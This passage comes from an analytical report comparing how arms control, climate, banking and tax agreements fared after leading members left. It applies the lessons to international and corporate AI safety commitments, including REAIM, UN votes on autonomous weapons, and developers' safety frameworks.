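All five governments were responding to the same neighbour, Russia, and this seems to explain their exits better than contagion does. They did coordinate, and the Polish and Baltic defence ministers recommended withdrawal in a joint statement in March 2025. But more than 160 states stayed in, most of them far from Russia. Russia itself had never joined, so a powerful state that stays outside an agreement can evidently weaken it as much as one that leaves.

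### Did the exits cause the build-ups?

A state usually leaves an arms control agreement when it already wants weapons that the agreement forbids, so a build-up after the exit might have happened anyway. The order of events helps to separate the effect of the exit from the effect of already wanting the weapons.

Japan's exit from the Washington Treaty did not start the naval arms race, since most of the causes predated Japan's notice that it would leave. *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada, 1993) uses Japanese naval records to trace strong and growing opposition to the limits among officers after 1922, which ended in an open clash over the treaty of 1930. Japan had seized Manchuria in 1931. The American programme of 102 ships came nine months before Japan's notice and would have gone ahead even if Japan had stayed, because it only filled the existing treaty allowance. Japan's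 exit made the *Yamato* legal and ended its duty to report new ships, which probably made the competition larger and more secretive.

Iran is the clearest case of the reverse. It kept to the limits for a year after the American exit, exceeded them only after the sanctions had taken effect, and presented its first steps as a response. The later steps had other causes as well. Iran's parliament ordered enrichment to 20 percent after a leading nuclear scientist was killed in November 2020, and enrichment to 60 percent followed sabotage at a nuclear site. Talks on an American return failed in 2022, and Iran was partly to blame. Still, it seems very unlikely that Iran would have had 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium by 2025 if the United States had stayed.

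The INF Treaty is an intermediate case. Russia had its missile before the United States left, so the exit cannot have caused it. But the United States had to leave before it could lawfully test or deploy its own missiles, which it wanted partly because of China, whose missiles the treaty had never limited. Between the suspension of New START and the treaty's expiry, the main loss was information, since neither side was known to have greatly exceeded the limits. The ABM Treaty exit shows that the effects of leaving can take well over a decade to judge. Both arsenals were still shrinking ten years after the exit, and the weapons that Putin described as the response appeared in the sixteenth year.

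| Agreement and exit | Procedure | Main reason given | Response of rivals and allies | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty: Japan, 1934 | Two years' notice, ending it for all | Unequal ratios | Three powers signed a weaker treaty, then raised its limits | Limits per ship and shared building plans, until 1939 |
| ABM Treaty: United States, 2001 | Six months' notice | Missile threats from other states and terrorists | Russia dropped START II; both sides cut warheads | Limits on offensive weapons |
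| Iran agreement: United States, 2018 | Announcement; no exit clause | Expiring limits; missiles not covered | Europeans stayed; Iran exceeded the limits from 2019 | The snapback procedure, until 2025 |
| INF Treaty: United States, 2019 | Six months' notice | Russian violation | Both sides tested or deployed new missiles | Russia's declared restraint, until 2025 |
| New START: Russia, 2023 | Suspension, then expiry in 2026 | American support for Ukraine | The United States withheld data | Numerical limits, by Russia's promise, until expiry |
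| Non-Proliferation Treaty: North Korea, 2003 | Disputed notice | Hostile American policy | No other party left | The treaty |
| Landmine convention: five states, 2025 | Six months' notice | The threat from Russia | More than 160 states stayed | The convention |

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Arms control agreements mostly limit objects that other states can count. A battleship takes years to build in a shipyard that others can watch, and a missile silo is visible from space. A trained AI model is a file that a developer can copy in minutes. The hardware used to train it is easier to count, so Finke thinks the strategic arms treaties may be the closest precedent for a cap on the computing power used in training. But none of the AI promises of 2023 and 2024 contains such a cap.

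Inspectors also gave the remaining parties to the Iran nuclear deal an independent record of Iran's compliance. When Iran enriched uranium beyond the deal's 3.67 percent limit, the IAEA could confirm it within days. The American declaration on military AI does not provide for inspectors.

The agreements with Russia had two main parties each, and the Washington treaty had five. In such a small group, one exit can end the agreement or remove most of its value. The AI declarations have dozens of endorsers, so a single exit is less likely to end them. Governments controlled the warships and missiles, but companies build the most advanced AI models. A government that wants to keep its promise may therefore need a law that binds its developers.

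Timing may be the largest difference between these cases and AI. Japan's notice gave the other naval powers two years to negotiate, and the first *Yamato*-class ship did not enter service until seven years after the notice. AI develops fast enough that a rival could respond to an exit in less than six months, the notice period in the ABM and INF treaties.

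## What happened when leaders left climate, banking and tax agreements?

No other country left the Paris climate agreement after either US withdrawal. An alliance of banks closed within ten months of losing its first big American member. The global minimum tax continued, but only after the other countries exempted American companies from most of it. These cases resemble the AI safety commitments more closely than arms control does, because they involve voluntary targets, competing companies or a group that had to carry on without its largest member.

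### The Kyoto Protocol without the United States

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited greenhouse gas emissions only for developed countries. The United States signed it, but no president sent it to the Senate, which had voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that left out the large developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy. In March 2001 President George W. Bush rejected the protocol for both reasons. Because the United States had never ratified it, this was legally a refusal to join rather than a withdrawal.

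The refusal nearly stopped the protocol from taking effect. It needed ratification by developed countries responsible for at least 55 percent of the developed world's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The American share was about 36 percent, so almost everyone else had to join, and Russia, with 17 percent, could now block the protocol alone. The American departure thus gave the next most important members more bargaining power. Later in 2001 the remaining countries let Russia, Japan and Canada count more of the carbon that their forests absorb. Russia ratified in November 2004, after the European Union had backed its entry into the World Trade Organization, and the protocol took effect the following February.

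Few countries openly followed the United States. Australia also refused to ratify until 2007. Canada gave notice in December 2011 and is the only country to have withdrawn after ratifying. Its environment minister, Peter Kent, argued that a protocol without the United States and China could not work, and that staying would cost Canada about 14 billion Canadian dollars. But Canada's emissions were far above its target by then, so it had a strong reason to leave regardless of what the United States had done ten years earlier.

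Japan, Russia and New Zealand also left the Kyoto Protocol's limits, by letting their targets end and accepting none for the second period, from 2013 to 2020. The amendment that created this period came into force on the period's last day. The protocol survived without its largest member, but its limits covered a shrinking share of the world's emissions.

### Two departures from the Paris Agreement

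The 2015 Paris Agreement is a treaty under which each party sets its own emissions target. A party must submit a new pledge every five years and report its progress, but no one can penalise it for missing the target. The United States gave notice in November 2019 and left a year later. It rejoined 107 days after leaving, based on the dates in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the Paris Agreement* (2025). President Trump ordered a second withdrawal on 20 January 2025 and claimed immediate effect. The UN instead applied the treaty's one-year wait, so the exit took effect on 27 January 2026 (United Nations, *United States of America*, 2025). The United States has since given notice that it will leave the underlying climate convention on 27 February 2027 (United Nations, *United States of America*, 2026).

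No other state has left the Paris Agreement. On 12 November 2026 André Corrêa do Lago, the Brazilian diplomat who presided over the previous year's climate summit, said that nobody had left the agreement or asked to leave the UN climate convention, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *COP30 fortaleceu multilateralismo, diz Corrêa do Lago* (2026). He has an interest in presenting his summit as a success, but treaty exits are public and easy to check. Argentina has stayed although its president, Javier Milei, is politically close to Trump, as The Brussels Times' *US leaves Paris climate agreement again, despite being world's 2nd largest emitter* (2026) notes.

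It is harder to tell whether the other countries lowered their targets. The UN's latest estimate is that countries' pledges, if carried out, would cut emissions to 6 percent below 2019 levels by 2035, down from an estimate of 10 percent a year earlier. Geo News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026) gives two reasons for the drop that don't involve countries lowering their targets. The UN took the American pledge out of the calculation, and the year before it had filled in many missing pledges with its own estimates.

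Removing a large member can also make the rest look better. The gap between what countries have pledged and what their policies would deliver appeared to narrow in 2026. According to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026), this was largely because the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) replaced the American pledge with a projection of current American policy, and there was little progress apart from that change.

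The best evidence on ambition comes from before and after the second exit. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), from a group of researchers who score national policies, finds that collective action has stalled for five years. If governments met their 2030 and 2035 targets, warming would still reach 2.6°C by 2100, the same as in the group's previous estimate. The stall began while the United States was a member under a president who supported the agreement, so the second exit cannot have started it, though it may have helped prolong it.

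Climate pledges became more ambitious around the time the United States first left the Paris Agreement. In late 2020 China, Japan and South Korea all announced dates for reaching net-zero emissions, as IISD's *The U.S. Has Exited the Paris Agreement. Does it Matter?* reports. Of the parties that had submitted new or updated pledges by 2022, 74 percent had strengthened them, according to the Congressional Research Service. By then the United States had returned, and governments may have expected its return when they wrote their pledges, so this record is weak evidence of how they would respond to a lasting absence.

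Many countries were late with their 2035 climate targets. Only 60 of 193 parties had submitted or announced one by 30 September 2025, according to Health Policy Watch. The Tribune's *Climate pledges put world off track* (2026) reports that the UN had 127 new pledges covering 154 parties by the end of August 2026, so most of the missing governments were slow rather than unwilling. Unnamed industry insiders quoted by DIGITIMES blame the delay partly on the American withdrawal, along with trade tensions and wars, but this is thin evidence.

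American conduct changed quickly. The country's emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, 70 percent of the total increase among countries whose emissions rose. Emissions fell or grew more slowly in all the other large economies, UNEP found, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. is a big reason for the world losing ground* (2026). The first year therefore showed no sign that others were copying the United States. The 70 percent figure also sounds worse than it is, because it leaves out the countries whose emissions fell. Global emissions were about 58.4 billion tonnes, roughly the same as the year before.

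### Estimates of the damage

The direct loss is the leader's own promised share of the world's effort. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) estimates that this loss adds about 0.1°C of warming this century. In a trade model by Larch and Wanner, which the Congressional Research Service summarises, the agreement achieves 38.2 percent less without the United States than it would if every country met its pledge. That calculation assumes that the other countries keep their pledges and that the United States would have kept its own if it had stayed.

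Sælen, Hovi and colleagues, in *How US withdrawal might influence cooperation under the Paris climate agreement*, tried to estimate the indirect loss as well. They simulated 162 participants, counting the EU as one. In simplified form, each country follows the rule

pledge = own effort + r × (what others seem to promise and deliver),

where r lies between 0 and 1. At r = 0.5, a country adds half a point to its own cuts for every point it sees others add. If all countries had the same r and trusted each other completely, one extra point of own effort from each would eventually raise every pledge by 1/(1 − r) points. That is two points when r is 0.5, and ten when r is 0.9. The same feedback works in reverse when a large country stops.

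The simulations compared the United States staying in the agreement with it delaying its emissions cuts by four years (one Trump term) or ten years (two consecutive terms). Each figure below comes from about 176,000 combinations of assumptions.

| American conduct | Runs that stay within 2°C if no country may weaken its pledge | Runs that stay within 2°C if countries may weaken them |
|---|---|---|
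| Stays | 0.64% | 0.47% |
| Delays four years | 0.33% | 0.23% |
| Delays ten years | 0.12% | 0.08% |

Comparing the rows is more useful than reading them as probabilities, since nobody knows how likely each combination is. A four-year delay reduces the number of successful runs by about half, and a ten-year delay reduces it by more than four-fifths. In one fairly optimistic scenario, the cuts lost in other countries exceed those lost in the United States from about 2040. To make up for a single term, the other countries would have to add more than one percentage point to their cuts in every five-year period.

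Sælen and colleagues built the direction of the effect into their model by excluding negative values of r, so no country can do more because the United States does less. In effect they assumed an assurance game. When r is zero, the American exit has almost no effect on anyone else. The survey experiments described earlier suggest that voters follow a good example more readily than a bad one, which a single value of r cannot represent. The model is better at showing how slowly damage would appear. Pledges take five to ten years to affect emissions, so the lack of visible damage since January 2025 is not yet strong evidence that the exit did little harm.

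What happened also matches neither scenario, because the United States left, returned and left again. It sent no official delegation to the climate summit in Antalya in November 2026, but about 120 American governors, mayors, members of Congress and local officials attended. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, recalled telling partners that Trump's first term was an aberration, and then he won again (Reuters' *US Democrats raise hopes of climate comeback at COP31 despite Trump stance*). The United States may find it easy to join a third time, but others may find it hard to rely on it to stay.

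### The end of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance is the closest match to the Seoul Commitments, because in both, competing companies made a joint pledge and then set their own targets under it. The alliance began in April 2021 under a UN finance programme, UNEP FI. Members promised to align their lending and investments with net-zero emissions by 2050. At its peak the alliance had nearly 150 banks holding more than 40 percent of the world's banking assets, according to Mexico Business News' *UN-Backed Net-Zero Banking Alliance Shuts Down* (2025).

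| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | Goldman Sachs leaves, then Wells Fargo, Citigroup and Bank of America |
| January 2025 | Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan Chase leave, then Canada's largest banks |
| March 2025 | Large Japanese banks begin to leave |
| April 2025 | The remaining members loosen the rules |
| July and August 2025 | HSBC, Barclays and UBS leave |
| 27 August 2025 | The steering group opens a vote on ending membership |
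| 3 October 2025 | The alliance announces that members have voted to close it |

The April change loosened the requirement to align with 1.5°C of warming to an aim of staying well below 2°C, and turned much of the rulebook into guidance. Members kept leaving, and the steering group then proposed to end membership altogether and keep only the guidance. UNEP FI (2025) described this proposal as a response to "member input". A similar body for asset managers had already suspended its work in January, shortly after BlackRock, the largest asset manager, left (ESG Dive, 2025).

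American politicians had attacked the alliance for years. In 2022, nineteen state attorneys general demanded documents from the six large American banks about their membership. Republican lawmakers argued that the alliance breached antitrust law because competitors who agree to deny an industry credit are running a boycott. Reuters' *UN-backed net-zero banking alliance ceases operations* (2025) lists the antitrust allegation as part of the background to the closure. The alliance responded that each bank set its own targets and chose its own clients. No court ruled on whether the alliance broke the law, but a bank could face years of investigation even if it never lost a case.

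The six banks had faced the legal threat for two years before they left, so it cannot fully explain their departure. They left between early December 2024 and early January 2025, just after Trump's election, and AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025) dates the alliance's losses from that point. The election made membership riskier, because federal action against the banks became more likely, and less useful, because new climate rules became much less likely.

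Earlier exits and pressure from officials probably both contributed to the later departures. The big Canadian, Japanese, British and Swiss banks all do a great deal of business in the United States, so the same officials could put pressure on them. Each exit also left the remaining members easier to single out. The order of events does not show how much each cause contributed.

The collapse probably didn't change lending much, because the pledge may have had little effect to begin with. In *Business as Usual* (2024), Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez examined European loan records and found that banks with climate commitments cut credit to polluting industries no more than other banks did. The study covers the effects of joining, and banks might still lend more freely now that the alliance no longer monitors them. The guidance remains public, and UNEP FI counts more than 500 targets that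 almost 150 banks had set for particular industries. A bank can keep such a target after leaving, but it no longer has to explain to the alliance why it missed or dropped the target.

### The settlement on the global minimum tax

In October 2021, more than 130 countries, including the United States, agreed that large multinational companies should pay at least 15 percent tax on their profits in every country where they operate. The agreement was political, so each country had to pass its own law to carry it out. Dozens of countries did, but the US Congress did not.

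Three taxes enforce the minimum, and they apply in order. The country where a company earns low-taxed profits may collect the difference through a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, the parent company's country may collect it under the income inclusion rule. If neither does, other countries where the group operates may collect it under the undertaxed profits rule. This last rule protected the agreement against a country staying out, since other countries could tax American groups even if the United States never took part.

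On 20 January 2025 Trump declared that the deal had no force in the United States and ordered officials to prepare a response to countries that taxed American companies under it. Congress then drafted a tax aimed at investors and companies from those countries. In June the other G7 members agreed to exempt American corporate groups from the second and third taxes, and in return American lawmakers removed the proposed tax from their bill, according to RSM, an accounting firm. The wider group of 147 countries accepted the arrangement on 5 January 2026 (RSM).

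The exemption is open to groups from any country whose tax system is strong enough, but so far only the United States qualifies, as A&O Shearman's *The side-by-side package and the global minimum tax* explains. The exemption does not cover domestic top-up taxes. Suppose a French group and an American group each earn €100 million in a country that taxes them at 5 percent. Ignoring the deductions for staff and buildings, each pays €10 million less than the minimum.

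| Does the low-tax country have a top-up tax? | French group pays | American group pays |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | €10 million to that country | €10 million to that country |
| No | €10 million to France | Nothing under the global rules |

The official reason for the exemption is that American law already taxes domestic and foreign profits robustly enough (Mayer Brown, 2026). This is partly true, because the United States has its own minimum tax on foreign profits. But the rate is slightly below 15 percent, and a company can average its taxes across countries, so high taxes in Germany can make up for low taxes in a tax haven. The global rules do not allow this averaging.

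The other countries kept much of the minimum tax. Grant Thornton notes that American groups still owe the full tax for 2024 and 2025 and must keep filing reports. Groups from other countries remain subject to all three taxes. The EU has confirmed that the exemption applies under its own law, according to Fenwick's *What the OECD’s Pillar Two Side-by-Side Safe Harbor Means for US Multinationals* (2026), so it adjusted its minimum tax rather than repealing it.

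The side-by-side deal also weakened, less visibly, the incentive that held the system together. A low-tax country had good reason to adopt a top-up tax, because if it didn't collect the money, another government would. That is no longer true for American companies, so a country that wants to attract them could gain by dropping its top-up tax. European companies can also complain that they compete under stricter rules. The countries have planned reviews, and Bloomberg Government's *‘Side by Side’ Global Tax Deal Tests Pillar Two’s Staying Power* (2026) calls the package pragmatic but identifies points of stress in its design.

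The settlement fits the bargaining account of withdrawal far better than the lapse of the American declaration on military AI did.

### Survival, collapse and accommodation

| | Paris Agreement | Net-Zero Banking Alliance | Global minimum tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Survival without the leader | Collapse | Accommodation of the leader |
| Members | States | Companies | States |
| Legal basis | Treaty, with targets that parties set themselves | Voluntary pledge | Political deal, then national laws |
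| Could the leader punish those who stayed? | Yes, but it seldom did so for membership | Yes, through investigations and lost business | Yes, through a new tax |
| Could the others impose a cost on the leader? | Hardly | No | Yes, by taxing its companies |
| What remained | All other members, with stalled ambition | Guidance and individual targets | The full rules for companies from other countries |

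How a leader treats those who stay seems to matter more than its departure. Countries that stayed in the Paris Agreement risked little because they set their own targets and the United States did not generally punish membership. The banks faced a government that could investigate them, and they had nothing to threaten in return. Such pressure can also work on states. In October 2025, American threats of tariffs and visa restrictions helped delay a charge on shipping emissions by a year.

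An accommodation required both sides to have leverage. The United States had a reason to negotiate over the minimum tax because other countries had already passed laws that would cost American companies money. It also had a specific objection that an exemption could meet. The banks that left the alliance no longer wanted to be members at all, so looser rules offered them little.

Three cases cannot show which of these conditions matters most. They differ in almost every row of the table, and there are more rows than cases. The cases are also not independent, because the same American administration drove the second Paris exit and the tax dispute, and its election preceded the banks' departures. Kyoto and Paris make a slightly better comparison because they share a subject and a leader. Kyoto was not yet in force when the United States rejected it, which gave Russia a veto. The Paris Agreement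 was already in force, so its members could continue without anyone's further consent. But climate politics and the cost of clean energy also changed a great deal between the two cases.

The cases are stronger as counterexamples. The Paris Agreement shows that other members don't always follow a leader out, and the banking alliance shows that weakening the rules doesn't always keep members in. The labels also exaggerate the differences between the cases because they describe what happened to the institutions, not how their members behaved. The other Paris members stayed, but their collective effort stalled. The alliance closed, but there was no clear evidence that its members had ever lent differently from other banks.

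Like the Paris Agreement, the states' AI declarations ask little of those who stay, but they lack its regular pledges and reports. The companies' AI pledges share the banking alliance's weakness, which is that most of the leading signatories depend on a single government that could make it expensive to keep a joint promise.

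## What has happened to the AI arrangements since?

Almost no other state has joined the United States in voting against military AI resolutions at the UN, but far fewer states endorsed the latest REAIM text than the previous one. American opposition had different effects because the forums have different decision rules. At REAIM each state signs or stays out, in the General Assembly a majority decides, and at a Geneva conference in November 2026 any one state could block the result. Among developers, much of the retreat came before Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, so that part can't have been a response to Anthropic's decision.

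### Fewer endorsements at REAIM

When the A Coruña summit closed on 5 February 2026, 35 of the 85 states attending had endorsed Pathways to Action, as Waldersee reported. RSIS counted 40 three weeks later, and Spain's foreign ministry has since listed 45 on its website.

| Summit | Endorsers | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | More than 60 by Hoekstra's count, more than 50 by RSIS's | Yes | Yes |
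| Seoul, 2024 | 61 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | 35 at the close, later 45 | No | No |

Ten governments endorsed the text late, which suggests that some needed more time and had no real objection to it. Even so, the Spanish list is 16 states short of the Seoul total.

RSIS thinks that states lost some momentum while the REAIM summit slipped from 2025 into 2026. That may be true of REAIM, but states were still interested in military AI. In December 2025, during the delay, 167 states voted for the UN resolution on the subject, by the UN's count. The Netherlands and South Korea, which had started REAIM, also sponsored the resolution. RSIS therefore rejects the idea that the UN process drew states away from the summits. The two countries' role in both shows that they did not mean the processes to compete, though a small foreign ministry might still decide that one is enough.

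Tension between Europe and Washington can directly explain only part of the fall. Several delegates told Waldersee that uncertainty about transatlantic relations had made some countries hesitate to sign joint agreements, and RSIS mentions fears in the weeks before the summit that the United States might annex Greenland. But 22 of the EU's 27 members are on the Spanish list. At least 16 states endorsed the Seoul text but not the later one. At most five of them can be EU members and one is the United States, so at least ten are from elsewhere.

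The five EU members that did not endorse Pathways to Action are Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia. All but Slovakia border Russia and had just left the landmine convention. The same four abstained in the 2024 UN vote on autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024). They may want to avoid limiting their choice of weapons, or to avoid annoying the United States, which protects them. But Finland, which also borders Russia and left the landmine convention, endorsed Pathways to Action, as did Ukraine while at war.

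More concrete wording is probably a better explanation, because it accounts for states that would vote yes at the UN but not sign at A Coruña. One of the text's 20 principles encourages states to share information on how they oversee military AI "where consistent with national security". Supporting that involves more than voting for further talks. The direct evidence is limited, though, and comes mainly from Afina's remark that some states were uneasy about more concrete policies. The American refusal may also have discouraged other states, and the counts can't separate that effect from other causes.

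The text was also less ambitious in some respects. The Global Commission on REAIM, an expert body attached to the summits, made five core recommendations in September 2025, but RSIS found only two of them in Pathways to Action. The states left out a binding agreement on human control over nuclear launch decisions, a permanent forum for dialogue, and a network of experts to help countries with less experience.

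Pathways to Action omits the Seoul Blueprint's passage on human control over nuclear decisions. That passage was reportedly China's main reason for refusing to endorse the Blueprint, but China refused to endorse the new text as well. The remaining endorsers therefore lost the principle without gaining the support of either leading power.

The summit ended with no sign of a fourth in 2027. RSIS argues that another summit should focus on carrying out the principles rather than producing a new document. It would first need a host, and both founding countries have already held one.

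### A steady majority at the United Nations

States vote twice on a disarmament resolution, first in the General Assembly's First Committee and some weeks later in the full Assembly. Attendance differs between the two, so a committee vote is comparable only with other committee votes. The table gives votes for, votes against and abstentions on autonomous weapons.

| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly | American vote |
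|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Yes |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Yes |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | No |
| 2026 | 163–5–9 | Still to come when the committee voted | No |

The committee figures for 2023 and 2025 are from Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur action treaty* (2024) and Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The first Assembly vote is in SGI's *Adoption of UN resolution marks a historic milestone toward new international law*, and the next two are in UN General Assembly records.

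In the full Assembly, yes votes fell by two between 2024 and 2025, which matches the reversals by the United States and Burundi. Abstentions fell by more than half, and no large group of states followed the United States.

The committee vote of October 2026 is stronger evidence, because support rose by seven votes from the year before even though the resolution now called for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) names the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. Burundi was no longer among them. China abstained again, along with Iran and Saudi Arabia, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*.

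Other votes on AI suggest that most governments don't support just any resolution with a worthy title. The resolution on AI in nuclear command systems passed the full Assembly with only 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. RSIS notes that every state with nuclear weapons either opposed it or abstained. Russia's draft on AI governance drew 47 abstentions as well as its 57 votes against, EconoTimes reports, so fewer than half of the states that took part supported it.

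The states that vote for negotiations on autonomous weapons do want them, but they do not include the countries whose restraint would matter most. Human Rights Watch noted in 2024 that many abstaining states had invested heavily in military AI. In 2026, three of the leading military developers voted no and China abstained. A government without such weapons can vote for negotiations every autumn without restricting its own forces.

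### A consensus rule in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons dates from 1980 and has 128 parties. It has five protocols, each with rules for one category of weapon, such as blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop a proposal.

For three years a group of government experts under a Dutch chair had been drafting "elements" of an agreement on autonomous weapons. In September 2025, 42 countries said the draft was a good enough basis for negotiations. A year later the number was over 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair told a preparatory meeting recorded by the United Nations. So neither the United States nor Russia blocked the report, while the group had still not settled whether the agreement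 would be binding.

Excélsior reports that early in October the United States proposed a five-year process to produce a non-binding instrument. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted negotiators to finish a draft protocol within a year (Løvold, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, 2026). Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, then proposed a slower version of their plan (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026).

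| Proposal | Time allowed | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Five years | A non-binding instrument |
| Seven states | 25 days of talks in 2027 | A draft protocol in 2027 |
| Schialer | 15 days of talks in each of 2027 and 2028 | A draft protocol by 2028 |
| Adopted on 21 November | Two years | An instrument whose legal nature the experts will recommend |

Khaama Press, summarising Reuters, reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. Some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate". The conference settled on "develop" instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, though NPR's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) gives the word as "elaborate". The mandate still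 allows the experts to recommend a binding protocol, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate, and Stop Killer Robots called the result "watered-down". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, considered it a significant achievement because a binding agreement was still possible. She has a point, since the need for consensus, which kept the majority from starting treaty negotiations, also kept the United States from ruling a treaty out. The United States did not get the five years it sought or a guarantee that the result would be non-binding.

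The compromise still favours the opponents, who can keep developing weapons for two more years and then reject a recommendation for binding rules as easily as they could in 2026. China's position is hard to predict. The researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde told Excélsior that China practises a calculated ambiguity by saying it favours a binding instrument once the conditions are ripe.

The majority could leave the consensus forum and write a treaty elsewhere. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did this in the 1990s, after the parties to this same convention had failed to agree on one. They got their ban in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China have never joined it. A treaty on autonomous weapons made this way might also have strong rules but lack the leading military powers. Consensus gives a weaker text, but one those powers have accepted, unlike Pathways to Action.

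### What continues and what it requires

The UN's informal exchanges on military AI, which the 2025 resolution scheduled for June 2026, are the closest substitute for the meetings under the American declaration. The agenda included existing and proposed norms, and the UN's disarmament office was to summarise the discussion for the General Assembly that autumn, according to Klare. A state can take part without changing anything in its own forces, whereas endorsers of the American declaration promised to apply its ten measures.

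The UN scientific panel and global dialogue continue despite American opposition. In the November debate on Russia's draft, Mexico called on states to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given to both. Zambia abstained and complained that developing countries lacked secure funding to take part properly in the second dialogue. The panel assesses evidence, and the dialogue lets governments discuss it. Neither can make a state test a model or restrict a developer, but the Bletchley Declaration couldn't either. The UN arrangements cover only non-military AI, so they can't replace REAIM.

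The international network of AI safety institutes has survived, with the United States still a member. The United States hosted its first meeting, in San Francisco in November 2024. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They compare methods for testing advanced models and sometimes run tests together. This continues some of the research promised at Bletchley, though the new name drops the word "safety" and no member has to act on the test results.

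In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a more formal alternative, a World AI Cooperation Organisation with headquarters in Shanghai. He emphasised sharing the technology more widely and coordinating national rules. An organisation with staff and members would be easier to sustain than a declaration, but the proposal did not include the limits on military AI that China had declined to endorse at Seoul.

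| Earlier commitment | What continues | What it requires | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| American declaration on military AI | UN informal exchanges | Talks only | Ten measures, and information on how states apply them |
| REAIM Blueprint | Pathways to Action | 20 non-binding principles | The nuclear passage and the United States |
| American votes for talks on autonomous weapons | The two-year Geneva mandate | Work on an instrument | A decision on whether it will be binding |
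| Research and dialogue promised at Bletchley | The UN panel and dialogue; the network of institutes | Assessments, discussion and shared testing methods | American support for the panel |

Most of the initiative on military AI now comes from middle powers such as the Netherlands, South Korea and Brazil, which have influence but not the largest armed forces or AI industries. RSIS describes them as muddling through in a vacuum created by China and the United States. They can host meetings, draft texts and restrain their own forces. If they stopped, China and the United States would be unlikely to take over.

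### Did rivals follow Anthropic?

One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers blamed Anthropic's retreat of February 2026 for undermining safety frameworks generally. The dates rule this out for two of Anthropic's main rivals, because OpenAI had added its competitor clause in April 2025 and Google had published the weaker version 3.0 of its framework that September. These rivals may instead have influenced Anthropic, which cited its competitors to justify the change. OpenAI's clause in turn resembles the exception in Anthropic's 2024 policy.

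Meta more plausibly followed Anthropic, since by June 2026 it had retreated from its own promise to stop. But it also strengthened other parts of its policy, which it probably would not have done if it were only copying Anthropic's weaker rule on pausing. xAI had little to weaken, and Mistral and Z.ai had no framework.

No company in the institute's index clearly weakened its framework because Anthropic had done so. No rival responded with a firm promise to stop even if others did not, which would have set it apart and might have appealed to cautious customers. The index covers little more than three months after Anthropic's change, and OpenAI took 16 months to revise its first framework, so a response could easily have come later.

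## What would make a commitment harder to abandon?

Quick detection is the most promising protection, because a party gains little by breaking an agreement if the others find out early and can respond. A long notice period helps only if the departing party can't use the time to get ahead. New American state laws can hold an AI company to its published safety policy, but they also let it publish a weaker one. With all these measures, a leading party is least likely to accept the strictest versions.

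### Notice periods

*Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) compared exit terms in 86 international agreements. It found longer notice periods where each party was tempted to break its promise while the others kept theirs, according to *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* (Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger, 2020). A limit on AI development would make that temptation severe.

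A long notice period gives the other members time to bargain or prepare and stops a state from profiting by a sudden exit, but a cautious government may sign more readily if it can leave quickly. *Exit Clauses* (Huysmans and Crombez, 2016) notes that more than half the agreements in a later sample by Koremenos depart from the twelve-month notice period that is the default in general treaty law.

Peacock and colleagues tested which terms attract members, using 619 environmental agreements from 1994 to 2014. Their model estimates how the notice period affects a state's odds of signing, adjusting for factors including the agreement's subject and how many states have already joined. The odds below are calculated from their published coefficients.

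| Notice period | Share of agreements | Odds of signing compared with 12 months, 2004–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 12 months | Just over 25% | 0.16 |
| Exactly 12 months | 34% | 1 |
| Over 12 months | 2% | 10.7 |
| None stated | 36% | 0.57 |

On these figures, slow exit rather than easy exit drew states in. But only about a dozen agreements had notice periods above 12 months, and in the data for 1994 to 2004 such agreements attracted fewer signatures. Because the result reverses between decades, it is a poor basis for drafting a treaty.

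The odds that a state would sign an agreement roughly doubled if it had already signed four agreements with the same notice period instead of one, perhaps because officials prefer clauses they know. The odds of signing were about one-seventh as high for agreements that let members punish non-compliance as for other agreements. An AI treaty could probably work with few members, but it would need the United States and China, and both have been wary of outside control.

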